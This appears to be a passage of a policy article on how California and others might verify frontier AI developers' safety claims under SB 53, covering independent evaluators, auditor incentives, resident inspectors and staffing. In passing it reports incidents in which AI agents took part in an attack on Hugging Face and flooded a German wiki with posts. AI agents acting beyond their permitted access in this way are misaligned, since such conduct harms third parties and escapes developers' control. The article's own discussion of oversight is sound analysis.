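Under some proposals, outsiders would judge the risk itself. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested requiring developers to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it found the report rigorous and the redactions justified, and whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. Two good evaluators could reach different conclusions, but officials would still learn where the experts disagreed and why, which they may not learn from a developer's own report.

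Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that month. He compared frontier models to airliners and wanted the government to be able to block a release if a model failed to meet high safety standards. Blocking releases would require an agreed pass mark, so it depends on mature tests far more than publishing a review does.

In a draft federal bill from June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed that large developers hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation would do both kinds of audit, checking compliance and assessing whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The federal centre that issued the licences could discipline poor verifiers and refer cases to the attorney general.

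### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

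METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how far this dependence can go. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Few non-profits could spend that much on a single inquiry without the company's help. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If models in that family tend to miss the same things, the one examining the logs might overlook the behaviour it was meant to find. None of this shows that METR reached a wrong conclusion, and its report contained plenty that embarrassed OpenAI.

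Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic also supports. Newsom's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. They also want it to license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill.

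Paying evaluators from a common fund weakens the financial pressure on them, but a company can still favour a friendly evaluator by giving it better access. Having the state assign auditors would deal with both problems if developers had to give every assigned auditor the same access. Officials would then have to judge which auditors were competent, and California has only begun to write the criteria.

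### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company could see decisions as staff make them, as well as the records that survive until a yearly auditor's visit. In a September executive order, Newsom asked his experts whether frontier developers should have to host a verification organisation in their laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. He also raised the possibility of outside verification for the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

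A resident evaluator could confirm which unreleased models a developer's staff were using, whether monitoring was on and whether managers had cut a test short. Confirming these facts does not require mature safety tests, and outsiders would find it hard to do before a model's release.

Earlier access would not guarantee a better outcome. If an evaluator had been able to read the incident log when OpenAI opened its internal security incident on 5 July, they might have asked that day whether any agents could reach the open internet. But they might also have accepted the explanation that satisfied OpenAI's own staff.

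In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees, and to let evaluators keep full editorial control. METR lacked that control when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve its post. A resident evaluator who could see everything but needed permission to report it would give officials little useful information.

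Experts disagree about whether legal requirements would help. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will test models for show, and thinks strong requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes.

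How thorough an expert review is probably depends on how precise the law is. If the law requires only "an independent assessment", a company can buy the cheapest one available. A law that sets the reviewers' level of access, minimum hours and right to publish leaves less room for a token effort. Lawmakers can write all three requirements without knowing how to measure danger.

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also advise evaluators to examine the incentives inside a company as well as its technology. Their guidelines call for expertise in subjects as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health. No evaluator has all these skills, so a company would probably have to host a team.

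Newsom's experts recommended a version of continuous oversight in which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. This would give regulators evidence not selected by the developer.

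But the plan leaves the hardest problem, how to test whether a model meets the state's standard, to the verifiers. If the standard says that a model must not give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, two verifiers could write different tests and reach opposite results. The recommendations have no legal force, and the legislature had not yet considered them in early December.

### Does SB 53 allow anyone to verify anything?

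Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects the state to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, and therefore to act only in fairly egregious cases. It also objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new version.

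Much of this has held up. Outsiders, not an official check, raised the alarm about GPT-5.3-Codex and found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with posts. Anthropic broke no law when it dropped its pledge to pause. One of the group's comparisons is out of date, however. The group praised New York's RAISE Act for banning the release of unreasonably risky models, but New York removed that ban before the act took effect.

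*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends the law for demanding so little. It argues that because the field has no agreed standard for dangerous behaviour, a state should collect information first and leave companies room to experiment. But it warns that the reports could become a "mere administrative formality" if Cal OES does not analyse them and share what it learns.

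It is too early to tell whether the law meets that condition, because Cal OES has not yet published its first summary of incidents. The commentary's claim that SB 53 gives the state the data it needs already looks overstated, since the law did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported. The author also predicted that legislators might turn to stricter measures if reporting became routine form-filling. California's experts have now proposed some, though in response to the incidents of 2026 rather than to any finding about the filings.

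The two sides disagree less about procedural audits than their conclusions suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants verification and minimum standards. The Reason Foundation's argument that the science is immature justifies caution about minimum standards, but it is not a reason to stop an auditor from checking whether a company ran the tests it said it ran. Cost is a better objection to those checks, though it weakens as developers' revenues grow.

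#### The Carnegie authors' middle position

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, its study of how to put SB 53 into practice, on 10 November. The paper, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, led by Scott Singer, begins with an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government checks their claims.

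Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had taken a similar view just after the law passed, in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, calling it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. A year later, they and their co-authors regard the law as a "critical first step" that should not be the last. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

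According to the study, much of the law's value is still undecided. California has yet to choose which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in frameworks, and how to sort incident reports so that officials deal with the serious ones first. The authors expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and they think other governments can use the results even if they adopt only part of the approach. These are forecasts, and the state had published no results from its confidential reports when the study was written.

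Their proposed order is sensible, since a state can collect facts before it can judge danger. But they say the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", which describes the law's aim better than its provisions. SB 53 leaves out much of the verification, since it requires no audit and gives Cal OES no right to inspect. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report supplied the study's title, had written that transparency alone was insufficient and that independent verification was necessary.

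Some of the Carnegie study's authors helped develop the approach it assesses. Singer co-wrote the 2025 report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led it. Cuéllar has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, now works at OpenAI, and another author, Michael Chen, has moved to Cal OES. The study discloses these moves and says that all three completed their work on it first. The study is still not an outside review, and few people seem to have the expertise to write one.

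### The staff who read the reports

Chen is also the main evidence that Cal OES can understand what it receives. The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit that advises the state, placed him there in June as the agency's AI science adviser (CCST, 2026). He had worked at METR, where he advised developers on their safety frameworks and helped with outside evaluations. His work at Cal OES includes critical safety incidents and the risks of internal use. He said he looked forward to reviewing developers' assessments of those risks, which the law does not require the agency to do.

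The Cal OES specialist arrived five months after the law took effect. In early 2026, according to Mondaq, the agency had not yet released an official reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead. CCST still employs the specialist and lends him to the state under an agreement. This may protect his independence, but it means he is not on the agency's permanent staff.

One adviser can probably read the summaries. If six large developers each filed four summaries a year and the adviser spent three days on each one, the reading would take 72 working days. Inspecting each company's records for four weeks a year would take another 120 days and leave little time for incidents. California could therefore manage its present law with a very small staff, but would need more people for a programme of inspections.

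Chen reports to the commander of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and works with a cyber policy team. In August the state put a new AI cyber defence programme in the same centre, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). The programme's staff will look for software flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. They could help him interpret a report of an AI agent breaking into a company, but judging a biology test takes different skills.

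CCST placed a second adviser, Justin Norman, at the Department of Technology. Norman has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, where he studied how to evaluate generative AI. He advises on the law's definitions and thresholds and will contribute to the department's recommendations to the legislature.

The attorney general needs investigators and lawyers who can read technical evidence. In February Bonta said he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He did not say how many people it employed. Legislators were considering a bill that would require his office to set up such a programme. He was then investigating xAI over sexualised images made with its chatbot, and has since taken on the inquiries into OpenAI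 and Anthropic and the lawsuit against OpenAI. The same specialists may therefore have to cover very different subjects.

The Government Operations Agency will also need people who can tell a good evaluator from a poor one, because the legislature has given it the task of designating verifiers. An earlier draft of SB 813 gave the job of setting standards to a seven-member commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. In June, the EU appointed a larger group of 60 independent experts, according to The Next Web.

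New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has no record to judge yet because its duties do not begin until January 2027. Large developers will share its running costs.
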